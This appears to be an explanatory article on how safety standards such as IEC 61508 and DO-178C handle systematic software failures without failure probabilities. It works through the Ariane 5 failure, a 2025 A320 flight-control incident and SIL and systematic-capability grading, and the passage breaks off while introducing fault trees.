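# How safety standards handle systematic failures without assigning probabilities

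## What is a systematic failure, and how does it differ from a random one?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with systems that must work correctly to keep people from harm, such as the controller that shuts down an overheating chemical reactor or the computer that moves an airliner's elevators. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as pressure in a vessel rising towards the limit its walls can hold. A safety function is an action that a system must carry out to prevent or limit a particular harm, such as closing a valve when the pressure is too high. Many safety functions are idle most of the time. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *ISO 61508 Development* (2024) describe the usual pattern, in which a "demand" occasionally arrives and the function should respond by moving the system into a safe state. For such a function, the quantity of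 interest is the probability that it fails when a demand arrives.

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems across industry. DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA, covers software aboard civil aircraft. Both rest on a distinction between random failures, which happen because a part wears out or breaks, and systematic failures, which happen because somebody made a mistake. The standards set numerical limits for random failures but ask for rigour in development to address systematic ones, which account for nearly all software failures.

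### Faults, errors and failures

Ordinary speech uses these three words almost interchangeably, and engineers mostly don't. A fault is a defect in a system, such as a cracked solder joint or a line of code that adds where it should subtract. An error is the wrong internal state that results when the fault comes into play, say a stored temperature of 20 degrees for a vessel that is at 200. A failure is the event in which the system stops doing what it is there to do: the heater stays on. A fault can sit in a system for years without producing an error, and an error can disappear before it does any damage, because the next reading overwrites it. (Aviation documents often use "error" for the human mistake itself, which causes some confusion.)

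A random hardware failure comes from wear, breakage or another physical cause. It happens at an unpredictable time, but at a rate that engineers can estimate. For example, the contacts of a relay in a lift's door circuit pit and burn a little each time they open and close, until they eventually weld shut. By running enough relays until they fail, a manufacturer can estimate how many failures to expect per million operations.

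A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, code, manufacture or operation, and it recurs under the same conditions until somebody removes the mistake. Suppose the designer of a lift specified a relay rated for half the current that the door motor draws. In every lift built to that drawing, the relay's contacts will weld under a heavy enough load. A good way to tell a systematic failure from a random one is to ask whether a new, identical part would fix the problem. It would if the relay had failed at random, but here the new relay would weld too because it has the same rating.

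Software doesn't wear out. A program's thousandth run uses the same instructions as its first, and a new copy has every defect of the old one, so all failures that originate in software are systematic. Systematic failures can also originate elsewhere, as with the undersized relay or a wrong figure in a maintenance manual.

### Failure rates and why redundancy works

A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of operating time. If a thousand sensors run for a thousand hours each and two of them fail, the estimate is two failures per million hours. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014), a talk to an industry association, shows an example data sheet for a position sensor that lists such rates, including 2.1 per million hours for dangerous failures that the sensor's own diagnostics miss.

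That rate converts into a probability of failure on demand. A failure that the diagnostics miss stays hidden until somebody tests the sensor or a demand arrives. If technicians test the sensor once a year, or every 8,760 hours, a hidden failure will have been there for half a year on average when they find it. The chance that the sensor is dead at an arbitrary moment is then about 0.0000021 × 4,380, or 0.0092, close to the 0.0094 on Reeve's sheet. Roughly one demand in a hundred would therefore arrive while the sensor is dead.

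The usual way to improve on a figure like that is redundancy, meaning a second unit that can do the same job. Suppose each unit fails once in 1,000 demands. Over a million demands, the first unit fails 1,000 times. If the second unit's failures are independent of the first's, it also fails on one of those 1,000 occasions, so the pair fails together once in a million demands.

All of this assumes that the two units fail independently. In general, the probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails *given that the first has*. That second factor is 1 in 1,000 only if the failures are independent. Suppose one failure in twenty comes from something that disables both units, such as water in the cabinet they share. The factor then rises to about 1 in 20, and both units fail together about once in 20,000 demands, about fifty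 times as often as the simple multiplication gives. As Reeve explains, IEC 61508 therefore calls for designers to justify any claim of independence by analysing common causes.

If two redundant computers run the same program and receive the same demands, they give the same wrong answers, so the probability that the second fails when the first does is 1. If the program gives the wrong answer on one demand in 1,000, the pair also fails on one demand in 1,000, and adding more copies doesn't lower that rate.

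### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the European launcher Ariane 5 veered off its path and exploded on its maiden flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. Lions (1996) chaired the inquiry board and set out its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure the vehicle's attitude and motion and send the results to the main computer that steers the nozzles. One was active, and the other ran in parallel, ready to take over. They had identical hardware and software.

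Both units ran a routine that aligns their measuring platform before launch. It had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, an older rocket with nearly the same software, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that both rockets would share the same software.

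Inside the routine, one instruction converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow in such conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected, because the processor's workload was capped at 80% and because they reasoned that the three could never grow large enough to overflow. They were right about the velocity value for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

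The backup unit stopped first, about 37 seconds into the sequence. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. With no working unit to switch to, the main computer processed the active unit's diagnostic pattern as if it were flight data. The nozzles swung to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

The units shut down as designed, because their specification required the processor to stop after any software exception. Lions traced that rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for such failures, since an exception would mean that one unit had broken and the other, presumably still working, could take over. On flight 501 the rule shut down both units even though neither had broken. Lions wrote that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system".

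Afterwards the board fed the real trajectory into a simulation with the units' software and reproduced the whole chain of events. No one could reproduce a random failure, such as a relay welding shut, in this way. The board also judged that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 motion would have exposed the problem. No one ran this test, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

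### Fixed faults, irregular inputs

Ariane 4 had flown with the same type of unit without this failure. The unprotected conversion was present on each of those flights, but the trajectory never produced a number large enough to make it fail.

A program is in effect a fixed rule that turns each combination of inputs and stored data into an output. For some combinations the output is wrong, and those combinations stay the same until somebody edits the program. The inputs vary during use, and a failure happens when the program encounters one of the combinations it handles wrongly.

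A shutdown program at a chemical plant might misread the pressure whenever a certain valve signals "closed" in the same tenth of a second that an operator resets an alarm. This could happen once in March, twice in August and then not for three years. A statistician with only the plant's log would see failures at irregular times, could calculate an average rate, and might well be unable to tell the log from that of a worn relay. The irregularity comes entirely from the timing of the valve's signal and the operator's reset.

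A systematic failure can look random from outside, and to that extent it can have a rate. But the rate depends on both the program and how it is used. Another plant running the same program, where operators never touch the alarm while valves are moving, would record no failures. Hardware failure rates also change with conditions, since a hot cabinet shortens the life of electronics, but engineers have long experience of how much. A software fault can go from never mattering to mattering every time, as the number conversion did between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5. Even if the failures in the log look random, a second computer with the same program would fail on the same coincidence, so the two computers' failure probabilities can't be multiplied as if they were independent.

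The imaginary plant's log yields a rate for systematic failures, but such a rate is hard to know in advance and easily changed. That is the better reason to doubt that these failures can be quantified. Reeve gives the conventional reason, that the events leading to them cannot easily be predicted, but nobody can predict when a relay will weld either. Researchers have modelled software failure mathematically as the result of fixed faults and irregular inputs. The same account is relevant to trained machine-learning models, whose mistakes developers routinely report as rates.

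### A hard case: the A320 in 2025

Some events are hard to classify as either systematic or random. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark when its nose pitched down. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa. The suspected source was an elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), one of the computers that turn commands from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces.

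On 28 November, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the event had revealed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 jets might need the fix. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the fix compulsory the same day. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) required airlines to replace or modify every L104 ELAC before the aircraft's next flight, except for short positioning flights without passengers. The approved replacement was the previous version, L103+. In the worst case, EASA said, the elevator could move violently enough to exceed what the airframe can bear.

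Physicists call this mechanism a single event upset. A high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips one stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The Belgian space-weather centre SIDC notes in *Single Event Upset* that no solar proton event was under way on 30 October, which makes a cosmic ray from elsewhere a more likely cause than a particle from the Sun. The particle's origin doesn't affect whether the failure counts as random or systematic.

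The important question is why a flipped bit was able to affect the elevator. Daniels (2026), who helped to write DO-178C, suspects in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that such flips are quite common at cruising altitude and that most avionics designs tolerate them. The main defence is redundancy, often with three channels that make the same calculation and a voter that discards any result that disagrees with the other two. Software can add further protection. On the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it. He suspects that L104 introduced a new function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection of this sort, though he says this is a guess.

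On Airbus's account, the particle strike is the random part. Nobody can predict when a particle will hit a given chip, but specialists can estimate how often it will happen. The systematic part is whatever in L104 let a single flipped bit move the elevator, which EASA has called "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". Every aircraft with L104 carried this weakness. Airlines addressed it by returning to the older version, which did not change how often particles strike. In the United States, about 550 of 2,007 registered aircraft of these types had a configuration that might need this change, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

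Some caution is needed because the investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. In July, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order, still described the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention radiation.

SIDC interprets the case differently and contrasts it with Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 that pitched down over the Indian Ocean in 2008, injuring more than 100 passengers. Australian investigators blamed a faulty sensor unit that sent spikes of false data and a design limitation in the flight-control software that could turn a rare pattern of spikes into a nose-down command. SIDC attributes the Qantas accident to an internal hardware and software problem and the JetBlue event to external radiation. The contrast looks weaker than SIDC suggests, because a physical event produced bad data in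 both cases and, if EASA's description is right, a software weakness let it through in both.

The pitch-down does have a rate in principle, which is the rate of particle strikes multiplied by the fraction that hit vulnerable data at a bad moment. Specialists can estimate the strike rate, but the fraction depends on a weakness that evidently nobody had noticed when the software entered service. An analyst who trusted the design's defences would have put the fraction near zero.

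### What a standard can ask for

A regulator who wants a dependable valve can set a numerical reliability target, and the manufacturer can respond with test results and field records. A target for L104 would have had to account for a mistake that nobody knew about. Reeve's data sheet for the position sensor lists four rates and a probability for random hardware failures, but it gives no probability for systematic failures, only "SC 2", a grade on a four-step scale of confidence.

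The board that investigated the Ariane 5 failure, chaired by Lions, reached a similar conclusion. The Ariane programme had treated software as correct until it was shown to be at fault. The board wanted software to be presumed faulty until the best accepted methods could demonstrate that it was correct. This places a demand on developers' work, but doesn't specify what kind of work is needed, how much, or how anyone would know it was enough. A standard that cannot set a numerical target for these failures needs to settle those questions.

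## How does IEC 61508 grade software without a failure rate?

Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of industrial shutdown systems from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety specialists doubted that they belonged in such systems. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that software was harder to verify than wiring and easier to change. Its faults could also stay hidden for long periods until some operating condition triggered them, and the profession had no widely accepted way of developing it. IEC 61508, published in 1998, was an attempt to agree on one.

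The standard has seven parts, and anyone who claims to comply must follow the first four. Part 2 covers hardware and Part 3 covers software, and both use the same four-step scale. Each step has a range of permitted failure figures for hardware and a list of development practices for software, with stricter lists at higher steps.

### The SIL table

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, set out the figures for random hardware failures at each grade:

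| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to functions that sit idle until a demand arrives, such as an overpressure trip. The right-hand column applies to functions that work often or continuously, such as railway signalling. A dangerous failure is one that stops the function from protecting people. A valve that closes for no reason has also failed, but in the safe direction. Lundteigen and Rausand interpret the SIL 2 figures as less than one failure in 100 demands or, in continuous use, less than one in 100 years. SIL 3 is normally the highest grade in the process industry, for functions such as isolating an oil well. Critical railway signalling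 functions often need SIL 4.

A risk analysis determines the grade a function needs. Suppose the pressure in a vessel runs away once in eight years on average, and the operator will tolerate at most one rupture in 10,000 years. The trip that guards the vessel must then fail on no more than one demand in 1,250, a probability of 0.0008, so it needs SIL 3.

That target applies to the whole safety function, so the sensor, the controller and the valve have to share it. The position sensor on Reeve's data sheet has a probability of failure on demand of 0.0094, which by itself falls just inside the SIL 2 range. In a SIL 2 function, it would leave only 0.0006 for the controller and the valve together. Strictly, a sensor can only be suitable for use in a SIL 2 function, although salespeople talk of "SIL 2 sensors".

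### What limits the SIL a design can claim

Engineers check a design in three ways, and the lowest result determines the SIL they can claim for it. They add up the subsystems' hardware failure probabilities and compare the sum with the table. They check the architectural constraints, which limit the SIL that a subsystem can reach with a given amount of redundancy. They also check systematic capability, which concerns mistakes in design and development.

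The architectural constraints apply however low the calculated probability of failure is. The usual argument for them is that the calculation depends on failure data, which may be too optimistic, so a demanding function should have some spare hardware regardless. The constraints depend on hardware fault tolerance and safe failure fraction. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults a subsystem can have and still work. For example, three pressure sensors that trip the system when any two of them agree have a fault tolerance of one. The safe failure fraction is the share of an element's failures that are either harmless or caught by its own diagnostics.

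Reeve's position sensor has about 8.1 failures per million hours, of which about 6.0 are harmless or detected, so its safe failure fraction is 74%. For a complex element with that fraction and no backup, Part 2 allows SIL 1 at most. A function that relied on the sensor alone could therefore claim only SIL 1, even though the sensor has a failure probability in the SIL 2 range and a systematic capability of SC 2.

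### Systematic capability

Systematic capability (SC) is a measure, from SC 1 to SC 4, of confidence that an element's protection against systematic failures is good enough for a given SIL. An element with SC 2 can serve in functions up to SIL 2. The second edition of the standard introduced the term in 2010. The first edition already had most of the underlying requirements, but users had applied them in different ways.

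The grade covers a stated function of the element, and it holds only when people install, use and maintain the element as its safety manual instructs. Reeve gives the example of a temperature transmitter that has SC 2 for measuring temperatures from 0 to 100°C to within two degrees. The grade doesn't apply if a plant uses the transmitter at 140°C. The data sheet for the position sensor excludes its digital communications, so an engineer who reads the position through the digital port can't rely on the grade. If Ariane's inertial units had carried such a grade, it would have held only for the flight conditions in their manual.

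To earn an SC grade, a manufacturer normally follows the tables of techniques in Parts 2 and 3. The tables cover each stage of development, from the specification to the final validation, in which the developer checks the finished system against its safety requirements. For each SIL, an entry marks a technique as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or gives no recommendation either way. Part 2 also has some mandatory entries. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, has to document the reason. Part 2 adds a required effectiveness, from low to high, which governs how thoroughly the developer must apply the technique. Reeve reproduces the table for validation, which includes these entries:

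| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | Mandatory, low | Mandatory, low | Mandatory, medium | Mandatory, high |
| Expanded functional testing | No recommendation, low | Highly recommended, low | Highly recommended, medium | Highly recommended, high |
| Field experience | Recommended, low | Recommended, low | Recommended, medium | Not recommended |

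Expanded functional testing checks the safety functions under abnormal plant conditions. At low effectiveness, testers apply steady abnormal inputs. At high effectiveness, they also apply unusual changes of input, including very rare ones, which might catch a program that fails only when a valve signal and an alarm reset coincide. For project management, low effectiveness includes defining roles and training staff, and high effectiveness also calls for validation by people independent of the design. Field experience no longer counts at SIL 4, presumably because few products have been used long enough to support a claim at that level.

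The software tables in Part 3 follow a similar pattern. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, sets out the requirements for the software specification. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, structured ordinary language may be acceptable. At SIL 3, the standard highly recommends semi-formal methods, such as diagrams with fixed meanings, along with computer-aided specification tools and two-way traceability between system requirements and software requirements. At SIL 4, it highly recommends formal methods, which express the requirements in mathematical notation so that people or tools can prove properties of them.

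An ordinary-language requirement for the overpressure trip might read "the system shall close the valve promptly when the pressure is too high", which leaves open what "promptly" means and what happens if an operator presses reset while the pressure is still high. A state diagram would have a "normal" state and a "tripped" state, and whoever draws it would have to decide which events, including the reset, move the system from one to the other. A formal version might state that for every time t, if the pressure at t is at least 12 bar, the valve is closed at t + 0.5 seconds. Given a precise description of the program, a tool could then look for any sequence of inputs that breaks this rule.

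Ticking a technique off the list doesn't show how well anyone applied it. Annex C of Part 3, which is advisory, therefore grades the rigour of the evidence on three levels, which the guide quotes. The lowest level has few or no objective criteria for success, as when testers choose cases by their own judgement. The middle level has objective criteria, such as how much of the program the tests exercised. At the highest level, systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof, shows that the software has the required property. Annex C suggests the lowest level as a minimum for SIL 1 and SIL 2, the middle level where available for SIL 3, and the highest available for SIL 4.

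Under the standard, assessors should also be more independent of the developers as the SIL rises. At SIL 1 an independent person is enough. At SIL 3 the assessors should come from at least an independent department. They should come from an independent organisation if the design is new or complex, or if the developers have little experience of similar designs. At SIL 4 they should always come from an independent organisation.

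Much of the assessors' work is checking documents. Under the guide, they confirm that a software specification has a revision number, that somebody has reviewed and approved it, and that a sample of its requirements traces back to the requirements of the whole system. They also check that the wording is precise and unambiguous and that the requirements cover every mode of operation. An assessor who checked the Ariane 5 inertial units in this way would have had a fair chance of noticing that the specification didn't include the new rocket's trajectory. The association considers its guide usable at SIL 3 only under conditions such as independent oversight of the certifying body, and the guide doesn't fully cover SIL 4.

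### Routes 1S, 2S and 3S

The standard offers three ways to justify an SC grade. In Route 1S, the one described so far, the developer follows the required lifecycle and techniques from the start.

Under Route 2S, the manufacturer argues that an existing element has proved itself in use. This is attractive for a product that thousands of plants have run for years, but the record can mislead. For example, if a pressure transmitter's software occasionally freezes, a technician may open the circuit to measure the current, which restarts the transmitter, then find that everything works and record a loose wire. The log then contains a wiring fault instead of a software fault. The record also covers only the conditions in which those plants used the transmitter and the software version they had. An annex to Part 7 covers the statistics that such a claim would need.

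Route 3S is for existing software that was not developed to IEC 61508, such as a general-purpose operating system. The developer has to assemble much of the evidence that a compliant project would have produced during development, including what the software is supposed to do, how its design works, how it was tested and how it might fail.

### Why two SC 2 elements can count as SC 3

Two identical SC 2 transmitters still have only SC 2 as a pair, since both contain the same mistakes.

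Two different SC 2 elements together count as SC 3 if they are sufficiently independent and a systematic fault in one can defeat the safety function only in combination with a second systematic fault in the other. For independence, the notes to the rule suggest different methods of achieving the result, different types of equipment, no shared services such as a power supply, and no shared maintenance procedures. The designer can claim this increase only once, so, as Reeve explains, the combination gets the lowest grade among its elements plus one, however many elements it has.

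One of Reeve's examples combines three elements in parallel, two with SC 2 and one with SC 3. The group has SC 3, one grade above its lowest-graded elements. The architectural constraints would allow the group up to SIL 4, but its systematic capability limits it to SIL 3.

The rule for combining elements is more cautious than the arithmetic for random failures. If SC 2 meant one failure in 100 demands, two fully independent SC 2 elements would fail together once in 10,000 demands. That is an improvement of two steps on the SIL scale, but the standard allows only one. The caution is sensible because designs are rarely fully independent. Two manufacturers working from the same mistaken specification, for example, will both build the mistake into their products.

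The safety consultancy Kenexis doubts even the single step, and rejects the common claim that diverse devices make systematic failures unlikely. Elsewhere, though, it argues that identical devices can also gain a level if the manufacturer has taken enough measures to avoid and control systematic faults, or if the devices are proven in use. This is hard to reconcile with the clause Kenexis quotes, because one fault in their shared design can make both devices fail.

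### An overpressure trip, worked through

The trip that guards the vessel needs SIL 3 and a failure probability of at most 0.0008. Its designers choose two identical pressure transmitters, either of which can trigger a shutdown. A programmable controller reads them and closes two valves in series on the inlet pipe. Either valve can stop the flow alone.

Suppose each transmitter has 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours that its diagnostics miss, and technicians test it once a year. A single transmitter then has a failure probability of about 0.0022. If one failure in twenty comes from a cause that disables both transmitters, those shared failures contribute about 0.00011. Coinciding independent failures add very little, and the total for the pair is about 0.00012. Each valve has 2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours, and the same method gives about 0.00053 for the pair of valves.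 The controller's manufacturer supplies a figure of 0.00005.

| Subsystem | Probability of failure on demand | Limit from architectural constraints | Systematic capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical transmitters | 0.00012 | SIL 3 | SC 2 |
| Controller | 0.00005 | SIL 3 | SC 3 |
| Two valves | 0.00053 | SIL 3 | SC 3 |
| Whole function | 0.00070 | SIL 3 | SC 2 |

The probabilities add up to 0.0007, which meets the target, and the architecture also passes. But the designers can claim only SIL 2 because the transmitters have a systematic capability of only SC 2. A mistake in the transmitters' software could make both give the same wrong reading, and their maker has only done enough to justify SIL 2 confidence that this won't happen.

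A third transmitter of the same model wouldn't help, because shared causes already dominate the hardware figure and the third transmitter would contain the same software. The designers could instead buy SC 3 transmitters, or replace one of the two with an SC 2 transmitter from another manufacturer, preferably one that measures pressure by a different principle through its own connection to the vessel. With the second option, they would have to show that the two products are independent. This can be difficult, because both manufacturers may have bought the same signal-processing code from a supplier that neither data sheet mentions.

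Alternatively, the operator can add a mechanical relief valve that handles nine out of ten pressure surges. The trip is then allowed to fail on one demand in 125. That is a SIL 2 requirement, which the original design already meets.

### IEC 61511 and ISO 26262

IEC 61511 adapts the approach for the process industry, where plant owners and engineering firms mostly buy devices and connect them. IEC 61508 still covers the device makers' embedded software, while IEC 61511 covers the application program that a plant's engineers write for the controller. According to *SIL Part 3*, by the signal-conditioning manufacturer PR electronics, a plant can justify a device under IEC 61511 either by its IEC 61508 certification or by its record of prior use.

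IEC 61511, the process-industry standard based on IEC 61508, is more explicit than IEC 61508 about the limits of quantification. Kenexis quotes its statement that systematic safety integrity "cannot usually be quantified (as distinct from hardware safety integrity)" and its preference for a qualitative approach. IEC 61511 defines systematic capability (SC) but, according to Kenexis, never uses the term in its requirements. Kenexis approves, and warns plant engineers against treating a vendor's SC number as a substitute for their own precautions. A device's certificate doesn't cover mistakes people make when connecting it to the rest of the system.

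Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. At ASIL D the usual target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The part on software has tables of methods instead of a failure-rate target. The tables are much like those in IEC 61508, and their recommendations strengthen from A to D.

ISO 26262 also has a counterpart to the SC N+1 rule that works from the top down. The chip manufacturer Microchip quotes the definition in *System Design Approach*, under which designers divide redundant safety requirements among elements "with sufficient independence" to lower the ASIL of each. For instance, an ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, one for each of two independent elements. The development work for each element is then less demanding, but the hardware target for the whole function stays at the ASIL D figure.

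### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, points out that by the standard's own definitions a software SIL measures how often the software causes dangerous failures, yet Part 3 sets no requirement to achieve or demonstrate any such rate. Part 3 recommends methods instead, and Ladkin, who calls the situation "disastrous", knows of no reliable data that link the use of those methods alone to a failure rate.

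Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, also reported why many members of the national committees thought the standard had ended up like this. Testing finished software can't confirm any software SIL above SIL 1, and in practice can't confirm SIL 1 either, so the committees had nothing measurable to require. Ladkin didn't dispute that limit, but he objected that Part 3 didn't require developers to demonstrate any particular property of the software instead. Some companies can document the quality of their code, but their figures also reflect their culture and the continuity of their staff, which the tables don't cover.

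He also found the tables vague. They list "formal methods", a category with hundreds of members, alongside reliability block diagrams, a single technique for calculating a system's reliability from that of its parts. A developer could apply a formal method to one minor module and truthfully claim to have used formal methods.

Ladkin proposed replacing the lists with a chain of demonstrations. Developers would write a rigorous specification and check it for contradictions and gaps. They would then demonstrate rigorously that the design fulfils the specification, the source code fulfils the design, and the compiled code fulfils the source code. They would also show that run-time errors, such as a number too large for its format, can't contribute to a dangerous failure. He suggested failure rates for the software grades that are high enough for statistical testing to confirm, with a separate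 category for anything more demanding.

This would remove whole classes of mistakes, though not all of them. On Ariane 5, a proof that the velocity conversion couldn't overflow would have depended on the range of velocities somebody entered, and it would have succeeded with the range from Ariane 4's trajectory. Catching the error would then have depended on the check for gaps in the specification, and Ladkin acknowledged that experts disagree about what it means for a specification to be complete.

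The standard's defenders have a reasonable answer to part of this. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that a SIL involves more than a reliability target because the two failure measures mainly cover hardware. A target alone would leave out mistakes in specifications, programs, installation and maintenance, and the additional rules are meant to make the effect of those mistakes negligible. On this view, software has no failure figure because nobody could justify one, as IEC 61511 openly acknowledges, and a made-up probability for the controller's program would be worse than none.

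That explains why the number is missing, but it doesn't show that the listed techniques make systematic failures negligible, and the SIL 3 claim depends on this. Suppose the program in the trip's controller mishandles one demand in 50. The calculated 0.0007 stays the same, since it includes only random hardware failures, but the real function fails more than twenty times as often as SIL 3 allows. The SC 3 grade is the only part of the claim that gives a reason to think this won't happen. Trusting the grade requires evidence of what the techniques achieve in practice, and Ladkin argues that the standard provides none.

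Ladkin later put the objection more mildly, in a mailing-list message that Olwen (2020) quoted and answered. He wrote that IEC 61508 deliberately ignores probabilities of systematic failure and that the matter "is finessed" through systematic capability. He thought the general idea "sort of right", because software written thoroughly in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs, and compiled with trustworthy tools deserves more reliance than code from an unsupervised contractor. His remaining doubt was that, in practice, assessors ask whether a developer used formal methods but not how, why or for what. Olwen, who thought "fudged" was a better word than "finessed", complained of long experience with a tick-the-boxes mentality.

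Annex C partly addresses this criticism, because it covers what property each technique should give the software and how rigorous the evidence is. But it is only advisory, and its minimum level of rigour for SIL 1 and SIL 2 allows testing based on the testers' judgement.

### The third edition

The 2010 edition remains in force while IEC prepares its successor. In spring 2025, national committees voted on a draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). In that draft, the main technique tables are still binding and Annex C is still advisory. The vote on the final text is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, but that estimate was made before the final draft was ready.

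The new edition still uses numerical failure targets for hardware and grades software by the rigour of its development. The summary of changes for Part 3 includes a clearer distinction between the safety integrity level (SIL) that a function requires and the systematic capability (SC) that an element achieves, new requirements for development tools, and rules that extend the use of pre-existing software to SC 3 and SC 4. The new Part 1 will specify how independent assessors must be, and IEC has also clarified how the standard's scope treats artificial intelligence.

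The third edition's change to formal methods is the one closest to Ladkin's concerns. IEC (2024) published a separate specification on mathematical and logical techniques for establishing exact properties of software, aimed at projects that start from a formal safety requirements specification. The third edition refers to it and clarifies the requirements on formal methods throughout the software lifecycle. A developer who follows the specification should be able to state which properties the software has and how they were established, which is a large part of what Ladkin asked for in 2010. The specification still gives no failure rate, and SC grades are still based on the technique tables.

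## How does civil aviation grade software without a failure rate?

Civil aviation also sets no failure rate for software, but it grades software differently from IEC 61508. Engineers assess how badly a malfunction could harm the aircraft and the people aboard, and the severity of that harm determines how strict development must be. IEC 61508 recommends techniques for each grade, while DO-178C lists objectives and mostly leaves the choice of techniques to developers.

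In the United States, the legal requirement is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can show compliance and refers them to industry documents for details. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, on safety assessment methods. DO-178C covers the software, and European regulators accept its equivalent, ED-12C.

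### From functions to severity classes

Early in a project, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. They assess functions such as "control pitch" rather than particular computers, because the design may not exist yet. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, failure includes malfunction and unintended function as well as loss of function. For an elevator, engineers have to consider that it might not respond, might move by the wrong amount, or might move on its own.

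The result is a list of failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people aboard caused by one or more failures or errors. Engineers put each condition in a severity class, and the class sets a quantitative safety objective, the highest average probability that the FAA's guidance allows:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Highest average probability per flight hour |
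|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or pilots too overloaded to cope reliably | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

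The average is the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In words, "extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur at all during those hours. A successful type might have 5,000 aircraft that fly 60,000 hours each, or 300 million hours in total. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences is 0.3. The FAA treats the limits as orders of magnitude and may accept a result up to three times the strictest limit. It doesn't require a calculation for minor conditions.

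The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figures.

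The tenth and the hundred were both rough assumptions, and the severity classes also depend on judgement. Every later step takes the class as given, so if engineers rate a condition's severity too low, the numerical limit will be too loose and the development work not rigorous enough. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX, for example, gave a rating below catastrophic to unintended activation of the software later involved in two fatal crashes.

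### What goes into the fault tree

For most hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the manufacturer has to calculate a probability. It usually does this with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure condition and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it.

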